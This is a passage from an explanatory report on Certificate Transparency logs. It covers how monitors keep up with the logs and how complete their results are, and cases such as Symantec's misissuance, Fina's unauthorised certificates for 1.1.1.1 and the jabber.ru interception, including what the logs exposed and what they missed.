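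One log alone now grows almost that fast. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* lists 428,477 new entries an hour, or about 10.3 million a day. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data, reports 10.94 billion certificates for the first quarter of 2026, or about 120 million a day. That figure must count log entries rather than certificates, since each certificate normally goes into several logs and often appears there in both its preliminary and its final form.

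Ferry and colleagues estimate that one log needs at least 6 terabytes of storage a year. They count about a dozen logs for each year, so a full copy would take roughly 72 terabytes, much of it duplicates. They also give a lower figure, 10 terabytes, for the more than five billion certificates submitted since the start of 2025, presumably counting each certificate once. An owner can avoid most of the storage by discarding every certificate that belongs to someone else, but the owner's software still has to download and parse each certificate continuously to find perhaps a handful that matter.

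Certificates are hard to parse because many break the rules of their own format. Sun and colleagues cite research that found syntax errors in 21.5% of certificates. In their trial, even Censys, a specialist, failed to parse 2,895 of the 3,178 certificates that had extremely long lists of domain names. Attackers can evade software that skips certificates it cannot parse.

Many log operators also set rate limits, which cap how much one internet address can download per second, to protect their servers. In April 2025, Stradling (2025) reported in *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* that crt.sh had fallen about 90 million entries behind on a log run by DigiCert. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare replied that his company was about 100 million behind. Cloudflare could download about 70 entries a second, while the log was growing by about 120 a second.

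At those rates Cloudflare fell another 4.3 million entries behind each day. A backlog of 100 million was nearly ten days' worth of entries, so a rogue certificate in that log could have waited about that long before Cloudflare's software processed it. Cloudflare might have found the certificate sooner in another log, because Chrome requires SCTs from at least two log operators. Cert Spotter kept up by spreading its requests over four IP addresses, and Merklemap, another monitor, did much the same. Stradling said that monitors should not have to use denial-of-service techniques to read a public log.

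Palmer replied to Stradling that the problem came from CAs' incentives. A CA cannot issue certificates that browsers accept unless a log will take them, so CAs have good reason to pay for write capacity. The system also depends on people reading the logs, but that does nothing for a CA's business. Palmer proposed that Chrome require every log to let a reader with a single IP address download entries faster than the log grows. An operator that failed to do this would risk losing its place on Chrome's list, so CAs would need readable logs to keep issuing certificates.

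Joe DeBlasio, who works on CT at Chrome, agreed informally that tight limits went against the purpose of the logs. He said Chrome had been lax about enforcement and hoped to tighten it. But four of the six operators on Chrome's list were already missing its target of 99% uptime on their busiest logs, which made it hard to be strict. DigiCert responded by tripling the limit on some of its logs and said it was working towards removing limits except in emergencies.

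The newer type of log should help more. It keeps its entries in ordinary files, which a storage provider can serve without searching a database for each request. Ferry and colleagues downloaded about 50,000 entries a second from one of these logs over a 1-gigabit connection, while the limits on two older logs allowed at most about 8,000 and 10,000. But TechnologyChecker reported in its June 2026 update that only 17.1% of new entries went to the newer logs. CAs and browser makers have also agreed to shorten the maximum life of a certificate from 200 days, the limit since March 2026, to 47 days by March 2029. Sites will have to renew more often, and each renewal adds entries to the logs.

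### Do monitors find every certificate?

An owner who delegates the reading has to trust that the monitor finds every certificate for their domain. Li and colleagues tested this by searching five monitors for the certificates of 6,000 websites. They took the 1,000 most popular sites on the Alexa ranking in October 2018, and in January 2019 added 5,000 chosen at random from the rest of the top million. Nobody has a definitive list of the certificates for a domain, so the researchers pooled everything the five monitors returned and checked each monitor against the pool. The test therefore could not detect certificates that all five monitors missed.

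No monitor returned every certificate for all the sites. For the thousand most popular sites, Censys missed 12.6% of the pooled certificates, crt.sh 14.4%, Facebook 34.0%, SSLMate 47.1% and Google 52.3%. The monitors missed far fewer for less popular sites. For those ranked between 500,000 and one million, Censys, crt.sh and SSLMate each missed less than 1%, while Facebook and Google missed 6% to 7%.

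The researchers also ran a small test with 102 certificates they had ordered for their own domains, so they knew what each monitor should find. Four of the monitors found every certificate within eight hours of its appearance in a log. Facebook's monitor was still missing 21 of them in early February 2019, about three to four weeks after they were issued, and did not have the full set until after May.

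Ayer disputed the findings about his service, Cert Spotter, in reply to Kimura. He said that when he corresponded with the researchers in 2019, he learned that they had read only the first of several pages of results. He said they had also counted certificates from CAs that browsers do not trust, and precertificates that Cert Spotter left out on purpose because it returned the final certificate instead. According to Ayer, they could not show him one valid certificate that was missing. He sells the product, but his complaints are specific enough for others to check.

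The published paper addresses some of Ayer's criticisms. Only 7 of the 314,344 certificates it reports as missing came from an untrusted CA, and it counts a precertificate and its final version as one. Ayer acknowledges that the researchers adopted some of his corrections, but says their method of matching the two versions still fails for some certificates. He does not say whether the paging mistake affected the published numbers, so the 47.1% figure is weak evidence against SSLMate.

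A longer trial largely supports Ayer on this point. Sun and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Li's, built a program to query six monitors about nearly 4,000 websites every day for 52 days, from 25 January to 16 March 2020. It collected 964,050 distinct certificates. The monitors missed between 8.4% and 65.7% of them, but that counts every certificate a monitor failed to return on even one day when it should have. Far fewer were missing throughout.

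| Monitor | Missing on at least one day | Never returned | Time for nearly all late certificates to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% | 6 days |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% | 2 days |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% | 15 days |
| Cert Spotter (SSLMate) | 32.2% | 0% | 2 days |
| Entrust Search | 64.5% | 53.7% | 34 days |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% | 3 to 4 days |

Most of Cert Spotter's omissions came from two searches for very large domains that failed with an error message, so the user would have known to try again. Entrust never returned more than 5,000 results per search and did not publish this limit. The logs usually added certificates within minutes, so the monitors caused nearly all of the delay between a certificate's appearance and its discovery. None of the six monitors told users how long this delay might be.

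Both studies tested searches, but many domain owners rely on alerts instead. A monitor that loses results between pages might still send the right alert when a certificate first arrives. Sun and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to alerts, but they did not test them.

They traced the omissions to 14 probable faults in design or programming. One was that Entrust's search was case-sensitive, and it found none of the 1,428 mixed-case certificates in the trial. Browsers ignore case in domain names, so they treat "ExAmPle.com" and "example.com" as the same site. An attacker who tricked a CA into issuing a certificate for "ExAmPle.com" could have used it to impersonate the real site, and an owner who searched Entrust in lower case would not have found it. Censys had a milder form of the same fault and missed 17 of the mixed-case certificates.

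The monitors' operators had a mixed record of fixing faults. In November 2019, Google fixed an error in how it parsed some precertificates, but it told the researchers that its tool was not a monitor as the CT specification defines one and that people should not use it for deep security analysis. Facebook took almost ten months to fix a fault that lost certificates when results ran to several pages. It then limited results to the 10,000 oldest certificates, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired ones. Censys confirmed one fault and did not reply about the others. Entrust did not reply, so it is unclear whether it ever fixed its case-sensitive search.

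The monitor crt.sh did well in 2020, but in May 2022 it returned only 80 certificates for taobao.com, missing about 140, with no explanation that the researchers found convincing. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test since, so the completeness of today's monitors is largely unmeasured.

Sun and colleagues propose a new role, the watcher, to check the monitors. A watcher sends the same query to several monitors, pools the answers, and reports any monitor that left something out. Others can repeat the query, so they don't have to trust the watcher. The prototype needed less than three minutes and about 1.2 megabytes of downloads per website, which is little enough for an ordinary owner to manage.

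Its main weakness is that it cannot find a certificate that every monitor misses. It also discards most certificates that only one or two monitors return, assuming they were returned by mistake. In the trial this rule removed only 94 certificates, 52 of them for email and 42 with misread dates. But it could also remove a rogue certificate that a watcher should report, because four of the six monitors had missed it.

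*Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2018) instead proposes making monitors prove that they have left nothing out. Such proofs are inefficient with an ordinary CT log because it stores certificates in order of arrival. In the proposed design, the log also sorts each batch of new certificates by domain name, read from right to left, and builds a small Merkle tree from the sorted list. This places all the names under example.com next to each other. The monitor sends the domain's owner those certificates together with the entries just before and after them. If the hashes match the root that the log signed, the batch contains no other certificates for example.com.

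The owner would have to download at most a few dozen kilobytes a day for each log. Somebody would still have to check that the log had sorted the full batch correctly, but one honest reader could do that for everyone. However, the design depends on the second version of CT, which no log or browser is known to have adopted.

### Attackers read the logs too

A certificate also reveals that a website exists, and the site's name may show what it is for, such as webmail, remote access or a test server that its owner never meant to publicise. To test whether outsiders were using the logs to find new targets, Scheitle and colleagues created 11 subdomains with random 12-character names in April 2018. They mentioned the names nowhere and obtained a certificate for each. Anyone who looked up one of these names must have learned it, directly or indirectly, from a log.

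The first lookups came between 73 seconds and a little over three minutes after each certificate entered a log. Machines in the networks of Google, Amazon and two other hosting companies looked up all 11 names, though customers renting those machines may have made the lookups. A machine belonging to the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus also made frequent lookups, so some of these fast readers were defenders. Connections to the new sites followed, usually within two hours. One machine tried 30 ports, the numbered entry points through which a computer offers services. It was on a network known for ignoring abuse complaints, and the researchers judged the scan probably malicious, although they could not determine who ran it or why.

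Sun and colleagues cite two later honeypot studies, from 2022 and 2023, on the bots that read CT logs and the use of the logs to find targets. When Sun and colleagues tested monitors themselves, some took days to show an owner a new certificate. Attackers have an easier job because they can try any new site in a log without knowing whether its owner ordered the certificate.

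## What misconduct has reading the certificate logs exposed?

The best-known case involved Symantec, then one of the largest CAs in the world. It began in 2015 with a certificate that was valid for one day and ended three years later, when Chrome and Firefox stopped trusting Symantec's old certificate systems. People who read the logs made the two discoveries that started the case, but much of the evidence came from elsewhere. The wider record of CA failures does not show how often log readers find them.

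### Symantec in 2015

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a CA brand owned by Symantec, issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com. Google had not asked for it. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found it in the CT logs.

The precertificate was in the logs only because it was an Extended Validation (EV) one, and Chrome had required CAs to log EV certificates since January. EV means that the CA should have checked the applicant's identity more strictly than usual. At the time, Thawte could have issued an ordinary certificate for google.com without logging it anywhere.

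Google was unusually well placed to respond. It owned the domain, so its staff knew that nobody had ordered the certificate, and it made Chrome, where it could block the certificate's key. It did so and published an account within four days, whereas DigiNotar's rogue certificates had stayed out of public view for seven weeks. Symantec told Google that the certificate came from an internal test, and Google had no reason to believe that its users had been at risk.

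Symantec then searched its own records and reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. The certificates covered five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Three employees lost their jobs, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of the company's failures that Symantec checked for accuracy.

Symantec's count was far too low. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, writes that Google searched the CT logs for a few minutes and found more suspect certificates that Symantec had missed. Google passed them to the other root programs on 6 October. Six days later Symantec announced another 164 test certificates for 76 domains, as well as 3,073 for domains that nobody had registered, a figure it later cut to about 2,500.

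Log readers could not have found all of these without Symantec's help. Rob Stradling, who then worked for the rival CA Comodo, searched crt.sh for the serial numbers on the list of 164 (he counted 184). He posted his results in *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*, a discussion that Kathleen Wilson (2015) opened on Mozilla's mailing list. Apart from the google.com precertificate, he found only eight entries in the logs. He also had copies of three certificates that no log contained, at least two of them from Comodo's old scans of the internet. Symantec later said that it had issued several of the certificates he found properly, so they should not have been on its list.

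Nearly everything on the list therefore came from Symantec's search of its own systems. Log readers had forced the company to search again, but the logs held too few of its certificates for outsiders to do the search themselves.

Only the root programs could impose consequences. Mozilla said it would block the 164 certificates in Firefox. Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, whether EV or not, and warned that Chrome might otherwise show users error pages. It also told Symantec to hire outside auditors to check, among other things, that the company's internal audit log was reasonably protected against tampering.

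### Symantec in 2017

The logging order probably helped Andrew Ayer of SSLMate make the next discovery. On 19 January 2017 he posted a list of suspicious certificates to Mozilla's mailing list. Kathleen Wilson, in *Symantec*, copied his message into Bugzilla, the public tracker where Mozilla follows up CA failures.

Ayer had found four certificates for example.com from July 2016. ICANN, which owns that domain, confirmed to him that it had not authorised them. He judged other certificates by their contents. Some named a state called "1" and an organisation called "12" in Korea. Two of them covered test.com and ten similar names, most of which belonged to unrelated owners who were unlikely to have ordered a certificate together. He wrote of a third group, "I doubt there is an organization named 'test' located in 'test, Korea.'"

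Ayer could identify these certificates without the owners' help because someone had typed nonsense into the forms. A thief who wanted to impersonate a bank would have filled them in properly, so Ayer would not have had this clue.

Ayer had no authority over Symantec, but industry rules required the company to investigate his report. Under the Baseline Requirements, minimum standards published by the CA/Browser Forum (a body of CAs and browser makers), a CA must begin investigating a reported problem certificate within 24 hours. Ayer had identified roughly 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs. Of these, 127 came from Symantec's CAs, all issued by CrossCert, a Korean partner authorized to check applicants and issue certificates on Symantec's behalf. According to Symantec's *Issue T*, the company cut off CrossCert's access the same day. The next day it revoked the 31 certificates that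 were still valid, the oldest of which was about three weeks old. The example.com certificates were six months old by then, but had already been revoked.

Symantec already had an accurate record of what CrossCert was doing, but it was of no use until an outsider read the public certificate logs. Symantec's software flagged requests that contained words such as "test", including these requests from CrossCert. CrossCert's managers authorised their staff to override the flags, and the system logged the overrides. But according to Mozilla, Symantec had no process for reviewing that log. Symantec said that its cautious screening raised many false alarms, so staff cleared most flags after a manual check.

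Auditors had missed the problem too. The 127 certificates all dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016, but the audit reports Symantec relied on covered July 2015 to June 2016. To save money, CrossCert had also reduced the number of CAs its auditor examined, and the auditor did not mention this reduction in its report. Symantec's own audit for 2015 had listed a failure to review application and system logs among the company's faults. Symantec said it fixed this in January 2016, a year before Ayer's post.

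Chrome's engineers spent the next two months questioning Symantec. In March 2017 Google wrote that the scope had grown with each set of questions, from 127 certificates to at least 30,000. Symantec called the larger figure misleading and said that only 127 were misissued. Google was counting the more than 10,000 certificates issued by CrossCert and the more than 20,000 issued by three other partners, because it no longer trusted the checks behind any of them.

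Symantec's size made it hard to punish. In January 2015 it had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates, and its certificates accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox's usage data. If Chrome had rejected all Symantec certificates overnight, many users would have seen error pages on sites whose owners had done nothing wrong. Google therefore proposed to remove trust in stages, limit new Symantec certificates to nine months' validity, and immediately stop displaying the EV status of Symantec certificates.

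After months of public argument, the browser makers settled on a slower schedule. Gerv (2017), writing for Mozilla's root program, told its mailing list that Mozilla would adopt Google's date by default. He would have needed wider approval for an earlier date, because it would have made Mozilla the first to break websites. Meanwhile, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert.

Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the final stages. In April 2018, Chrome would start rejecting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it would reject nearly all the rest. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Chrome carried out the plan in phases. Mozilla scheduled similar steps for Firefox in May and October 2018. The last step came 21 months after Ayer's post.

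Mozilla's list contains 15 issues, not counting two that Mozilla struck out. People reading the logs clearly discovered two of the 15, the test certificates of 2015 and the CrossCert certificates of 2017. Symantec reported three itself, and three appeared in audit reports. The other seven include problems that outsiders raised and others found only during the 2017 investigation, such as the poor audits of Symantec's partners. Without the two log discoveries, the root programs might have kept treating the rest as separate lapses. Mozilla had received the 2015 audit reports, with their long lists of faults, and had not objected.

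### Deceit, carelessness and technical faults

Most of what the logs exposed at Symantec was carelessness. The company gave three causes for the test certificates of 2015: staff had kept issuing them for unregistered domains after a rule change in April 2014, testers had access to old tools that bypassed review, and the employees who should have checked requests were lenient with their colleagues. CrossCert's managers broke the rules knowingly, but apparently to help customers with testing. No evidence has emerged that anyone used these certificates to attack a website's visitors.

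More seriously, Symantec did not disclose some problems it knew about. For example, it discovered that three partners had issued EV certificates without the required audits, but it did not tell Mozilla at the time. Certificate logs could not have shown that Symantec knew this.

WoSign, a Chinese CA, is a clearer case of deceit. Browser makers had banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated hash function, from the start of 2016, and WoSign backdated certificates to get round the ban. It had also bought another CA, StartCom, without telling the root programs, which later removed both. In *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, Serrano, Hadan and Camp class both backdating and selling certificates for intercepting other people's traffic as business decisions. Universal logging makes backdating harder, because an SCT carries the log's own time. If a certificate is dated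 December and all its SCTs are from late January, any reader can see that something is wrong.

Most of the routine work of monitors is finding technical faults. In May 2025 SSLMate's Cert Spotter caught a fault in certificates from GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names that is also a CA. Each log accepts only certificates that expire within a certain period, usually six months long. DigiCert had told Apple and Google that the period for two of its logs ended on 1 July 2026, but had configured them to accept certificates that expired up to 7 July. Nobody noticed for almost a year, until GoDaddy began submitting certificates that expired in the six-day gap. Apple's software rejects an SCT if the certificate expires outside the log's published period, so Safari users might have seen a warning instead of the website.

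Ayer describes the repair in *GoDaddy Issues Thousands of Certificates That Don't Work in Safari (again)*. Cert Spotter raised its first warning just after midnight UTC on 30 May, and he wrote to DigiCert that morning. DigiCert first suggested correcting the published dates. Ayer pointed out that this would not help Safari users, and DigiCert changed the logs instead, at 22:04 that day. By then GoDaddy had submitted 5,079 of these precertificates. GoDaddy told Ayer the next day it was replacing the affected certificates.

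The repair was quick because software had checked every entry against a simple rule, a person understood the warning, and DigiCert could fix its logs within hours. No root program had to step in. GoDaddy did not have to publish an incident report either, because root programs treat this kind of mistake as a technical problem rather than a breach of policy.

A similar episode that December went less well. Ayer reported on his blog, agwa.name, that a week after he first published the problem, only five of the 16 CAs whose certificates some browsers would reject had fixed their systems. The other eleven had all issued more broken certificates in the previous two days. When a CA breaks a policy, it has to publish a report, answer questions and record the failure in its next audit, and it risks losing the browsers' trust if it handles the failure badly. None of that applied here, so most of the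 CAs didn't fix the problem quickly, even though the warning was correct and public.

### Who finds the incidents

The largest count comes from the WebPKI Observatory, a public dashboard of 1,690 incidents reported in Bugzilla between 2014 and 2025. Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, a March 2026 post, credits them as follows. The numbers of incidents are calculated from the percentages.

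| Who found the incident | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Root programs | 52% | 880 |
| Automated external tools, such as CT monitors, format checkers and community scans | 14% | 240 |
| The CAs themselves | 9% | 150 |
| No finder given in the post | 25% | 420 |

The post does not explain how the project decided who had found an incident. This matters because Bugzilla names Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla as the reporter of the CrossCert case, since she copied Ayer's message into the tracker. If the Observatory went by the reporter's name, it would have credited a root program with his discovery.

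Two reports from 2026 show that it can be hard to say who discovered a problem. In July a CA reported in Mozilla Bugzilla that it had broken a rule about test web pages, and labelled the incident "Self Reported". Its staff had noticed the problem during a monthly review of crt.sh and other outside monitors, so the incident could count as the CA's own discovery or as a success for external tools. In August, after an email from Chrome's root program, the Japanese CA SECOM (2026) filed a report about CA certificates for which it lacked the required approval.

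The other reviews use much of the same material, so they cannot confirm the Observatory's figures independently. Serrano and colleagues collected 379 incidents, almost all from 2008 to early 2019, from more than 1,300 Bugzilla entries and a few other sources. They recorded whether the CA had disclosed each incident, which doesn't show who found it. CAs had disclosed 67 of the 379, or 18%. The share rose from 8% in 2017 to 31% in 2018, and in January 2019 it was 12 out of 22.

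This is hard to reconcile with the Observatory's 9% unless CAs often disclose problems that someone else found, as SECOM did in its report.

Abbott, Blasio and colleagues (2025) analysed 597 Bugzilla reports on incidents up to December 2021. Their abstract describes a study of causes, types and patterns of behaviour among CAs, but doesn't break the incidents down by who found them. In *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, Ben Wilson (2026) used AI to help him review 141 reports for Mozilla and identify the causes of the incidents. Most of the failures came from CAs publishing inaccurate compliance information or from gaps in their automated checks, and he saw little sign of reckless behaviour.

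### How much of this is due to the logs?

None of these four reviews reports how many incidents were discovered through CT. The Observatory's 14% is the closest figure, but it could be too high or too low. It includes scans and format checks that may not have used a log, and it excludes incidents found by root program staff who read the logs themselves, as Google's did in 2015, and by CAs that spotted their own mistakes in crt.sh.

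The types of incident roughly indicate what log readers could have found. The counts below are from Serrano and colleagues, and the last column is based on what a certificate contains.

| Type of incident | Number | Could a log reader see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate fields that break the rules | 146 | Usually, from the certificate alone |
| Repeated or predictable serial numbers | 22 | Often, by comparing certificates |
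| Keys that are too short | 18 | Yes |
| Outdated hash functions | 15 | Yes |
| Actual or possible rogue certificates | 30 | Usually only with the domain owner's help |
| Certificates from a CA that the domain's public settings did not allow | 14 | Only with a record of those settings |
| Faults in the services that announce revoked certificates | 39 | No, someone has to test the service |
| Late, missing or misleading audit reports | 25 | No |
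| Intermediate CAs that their parent CA had not disclosed | 19 | Sometimes, by comparing the log with the CA's disclosures |
| Break-ins at CAs or their partners | 11 | Only if the intruder's certificates are logged and someone recognises them |
| Other | 40 | Varies |

The first four rows add up to 201 incidents, or 53% of the total. A competent stranger might have found these by examining certificates. Strangers must have found fewer than that in the logs, because some of the incidents happened before CT existed and CAs disclosed others themselves.

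Some evidence suggests that the logs helped expose problems. The number of incidents in the study tripled from 45 in 2016 to 135 in 2017. Serrano and colleagues believe that CT helped enormously in detecting technical errors, together with linters, new programs that check a certificate's format against the rules. But the rules also became stricter in those years, and the study does not separate the effect of stricter rules from that of better detection.

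The logs may also encourage CAs to report their own errors. Before CT, a CA could deal with a badly formatted certificate in private. Now anyone might find it, so Serrano and colleagues think that CAs have more reason to correct and report such errors before someone else does. If they are right, any count of who found each error will understate the logs' effect, because it will credit these cases to the CAs.

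However, the logs are becoming less useful for finding the kinds of failure that are now most common. In the Observatory's data, governance failures, such as missed deadlines and breaches of a CA's own written policy, rose from 21% of incidents in 2019 to 60% in 2025. Some of these leave no trace in any certificate. For example, in March 2026 the CA IdenTrust had to open a new incident because it had published its full report on an earlier one too late.

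### Who can punish a CA

Finding an incident is rarely enough to bring a sanction. The Observatory covers 16 cases in which root programs withdrew trust from a CA, and ten of them followed a documented pattern of incidents. The median time from the first incident to the loss of trust was 3.2 years. Failures in how the CA managed its compliance contributed to 14 of the 16.

The case against Entrust, another large CA, followed this pattern. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. According to CSHub's *Digital certificates & PKI* (2025), Google's reasons were compliance failures, unkept promises to improve, and a lack of measurable progress after publicly known incidents. Google was judging how Entrust responded to known problems and needed no new discovery in the logs.

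Few people do this follow-up work. In 2017 Mozilla's staff joined the discussion of 79% of the compliance reports in Bugzilla. By 2025 the number of reports had roughly doubled, and Mozilla's staff joined the discussion of only 8% of them and Chrome's staff 18%. Microsoft, which trusts more root certificates than any other program, made no recorded comments on any of the 1,690 incidents. This low participation casts some doubt on the claim that root programs found 52% of all incidents, though they may have found most of them in earlier years, or often raised a problem and left the discussion to others.

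The root programs do not assume that outsiders will be watching. In the reporting rules for the database of CAs that the programs share, CCADB asks each CA to list the ways it "got lucky" during an incident. One of the examples is early detection by an external security researcher.

### Misconduct that nobody found

These figures cover only incidents that somebody noticed and reported publicly, so they cannot show what share of all misconduct was found. A rise in reported incidents may mean that CAs are behaving worse or that more people are checking. Similarly, a CA with no reported incidents may be careful, or nobody may have been checking it.

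Some known problems are missing as well. GoDaddy did not have to file an incident report for its faulty certificates, so a count based on Bugzilla could easily leave them out. Ben Wilson looked only at Bugzilla's category for compliance failures, and a reader pointed out that reports about security vulnerabilities might be in another category that outsiders cannot see. Serrano and colleagues found that 59 of the 77 root CAs and auditors in their study had never disclosed an incident of their own. They estimate that tens of incidents are missing from the data if those organisations discover their own mistakes as often as the others do.

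The gap is probably widest for deliberate misconduct. Serrano and colleagues attribute 52 of their 379 incidents to business decisions or testing, the category that contains the deceit they know of. Any linter can find a format error, but a dishonest CA or a thief has good reason to make a certificate look ordinary. The study lists 33 incidents in which a CA issued or may have issued rogue certificates, and the CAs disclosed only six of them. Fifteen of the 33 resulted from a poor check of the applicant, which can produce a certificate with no visible fault. Even logging such a certificate does not ensure that the owner of the domain or address notices it in time, as the later cases of Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 and the chat service jabber.ru showed.

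## What was in the certificate logs but went unnoticed?

The unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 and for the chat service jabber.ru were in public logs for months before Cloudflare or the operators of jabber.ru knew about them. Lack of skill does not explain the delay, because Cloudflare runs both a CT log and a monitor, and jabber.ru had an experienced administrator.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

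Cloudflare runs a DNS service at 1.1.1.1. Devices ask it for the numeric address behind a name such as example.com. An impostor at 1.1.1.1 could see which sites people look up and send them false answers. About 60% of the queries arrive unencrypted, so no certificate protects them. For an encrypted query, the device checks a certificate that lists the address 1.1.1.1, because it can't look up names until it has reached the service.

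Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian financial agency that is also a CA, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. The table groups them by how long they lasted, using the dates in Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

| What happened to them | Certificates | How long each was valid |
|---|---|---|
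| Fina revoked them almost at once | 5 | 1 to 33 minutes |
| Fina revoked them later, before any public report | 4 | 19 to 42 days |
| They were still valid when someone raised the alarm on 1 September 2025 | 3 | 6, 45 and 99 days by then |

In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic explains on Fina's behalf that staff made the certificates to test the live system and entered the address by mistake. Fina had set no deadline for revoking test certificates, which is probably why some lasted a minute and others lasted months.

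The five short-lived certificates could have done almost no harm, but they were useful warnings because a log keeps an entry even after the CA revokes the certificate. If Cloudflare had read the entry of 18 February 2024 and complained, Fina might never have issued the other eleven. At least one of the certificates was valid on about 144 days. The one that lasted longest, from 24 May 2025, would have stayed valid until May 2026 if it had not been revoked.

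An outsider reading the logs could have seen that something was wrong, because one certificate named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and most of the domains listed alongside 1.1.1.1 did not exist. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, reported the three valid certificates to Mozilla's mailing list on 3 September, calling it "highly unlikely" that the applicant had shown control of such a well-known address. Yet nobody appears to have reported the problem in the first 18 months. Fina's certificates may have had fewer readers than those of other CAs because Chrome, Apple and Mozilla do not trust Fina.

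Cloudflare's own timeline shows what happened once somebody did notice. All times are UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September, 05:23 | Someone posts about a possible unauthorised certificate on Hacker News, a discussion site |
| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and misjudges it |
| 3 September, 02:35 | A second report arrives through HackerOne, with the same result |
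| 3 September, 10:59 | Someone writes to the CT project's public mailing list, and Cloudflare's team picks up the message |
| 3 September, 12:08 | Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 3 September, 12:16 | Cloudflare notifies Fina, Microsoft and the EU's list of trusted providers |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates |
| 4 September, 06:33 | Fina revokes the last of them |

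The message that Cloudflare acted on came more than two days after the first public post. Fina revoked the last certificate less than 20 hours later. The two earlier reports had gone to Cloudflare's channel for security reports, but this message went to a list read by CT specialists.

Few outsiders had any power over Fina. Ben Wilson of Mozilla replied to Zhang that Fina had never been in Mozilla's root program, so he could only encourage Fina to publish an incident report. Microsoft did trust Fina, and Unmitigated Risk pointed out that this exposed Windows and Edge users. Microsoft acted within about nine hours of hearing from Cloudflare.

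### Why Cloudflare missed them

Cloudflare admits to three failures. Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, so it could not have sent one for 1.1.1.1. The company also had not filtered the alerts about its own names well enough. It has so many names, and CAs issue so many certificates for them, that its staff could not read all the alerts. Finally, it had left alerts off for some of its domains because they were so noisy.

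Fixing only the first failure would therefore have added alerts about 1.1.1.1 to a stream that nobody could keep up with.

Cloudflare's customers had the same trouble. Cloudflare's free alert service covers more than 650,000 customer domains, and until August 2026 it sent an email about every new certificate, including those Cloudflare had ordered for the customer. Yang and Nakarikanti write in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that one such certificate can renew about six times a year. With one certificate per domain, renewals alone could have produced nearly four million emails a year. They quote a customer who had turned off the alerts on every site: "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end."

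Cloudflare solved most of this by letting the alert service check what the company had ordered. For each certificate, the ordering system creates a new pair of keys and now stores a hash of the public key before it contacts the CA. When an entry appears in a log, the alert service hashes the entry's public key and sends no email if the hash matches a stored one.

The alert service already had another identifier, a hash of the certificate's contents, but it didn't work for this purpose because the ordering system never receives the precertificate. The ordering system could compute the hash only from the final certificate, and by then the precertificate was in a log and the alert had gone out.

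Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 13 August 2026, seven years after the alert service launched and 11 months after the Fina incident. Customers still get alerts about certificates they obtain elsewhere. The new filter presumably has a blind spot too, since the key would match and the service would send no alert if an intruder ordered a certificate through a customer's Cloudflare account.

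Cloudflare called the detection of Fina's certificates "a lucky one". Browsers refuse certificates without SCTs, but most DNS software does not check for them. If Fina had kept the certificates out of the logs, they would still have worked against DNS software that trusted Fina, and no monitor could have found them. Fina's explanation describes the logging as a result of its mistake: "as such they were published on Certificate Transparency log servers." Cloudflare replied that there was nothing wrong with logging test certificates, and that the error was signing a certificate for someone else's address. Perincic later confirmed that Fina did not log one type of certificate used for payment services, and that 33 of these were valid at the time.

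### The interception of jabber.ru

Founded in 2000, jabber.ru is the largest Russian chat service that uses the open standard XMPP. In 2023, Hetzner and Linode hosted its servers in Germany. Someone placed a machine on the network path between the servers and their users, where it decrypted the traffic and passed it on.

To pose as jabber.ru, the interceptor needed a certificate that chat programs would accept. Let's Encrypt can check who controls a domain by sending a test request to the domain's server, and an interceptor handling all the server's traffic can answer that request itself. The certificates were therefore valid, and Let's Encrypt had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

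ValdikSS, a pseudonymous researcher who helped with the investigation, gives the dates in *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (2023). The service also used the domain xmpp.ru.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April | Let's Encrypt issues the first rogue certificate, for jabber.ru |
| 25 April | It issues two more, each covering both domains |
| 18 July | It issues one for each domain, and the Hetzner server loses its network connection for 19 seconds at about the same time |
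| 21 July | An outside scanning service records one of the April certificates in use on the Linode servers |
| 13 October | Let's Encrypt issues a sixth rogue certificate, for xmpp.ru |
| 16 October | The July certificate for jabber.ru expires, and the administrator sees an error message |
| 18 October | The investigators run network tests and contact both hosts, and the interception stops soon afterwards |

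The interceptor had replaced the certificate for xmpp.ru before it expired, but not the one for jabber.ru. Without that slip, the interception might have continued. The expiry error puzzled the administrator, because every certificate on the server was up to date. The investigators searched crt.sh only after they had started looking into the error, and found the six certificates, the oldest six months old.

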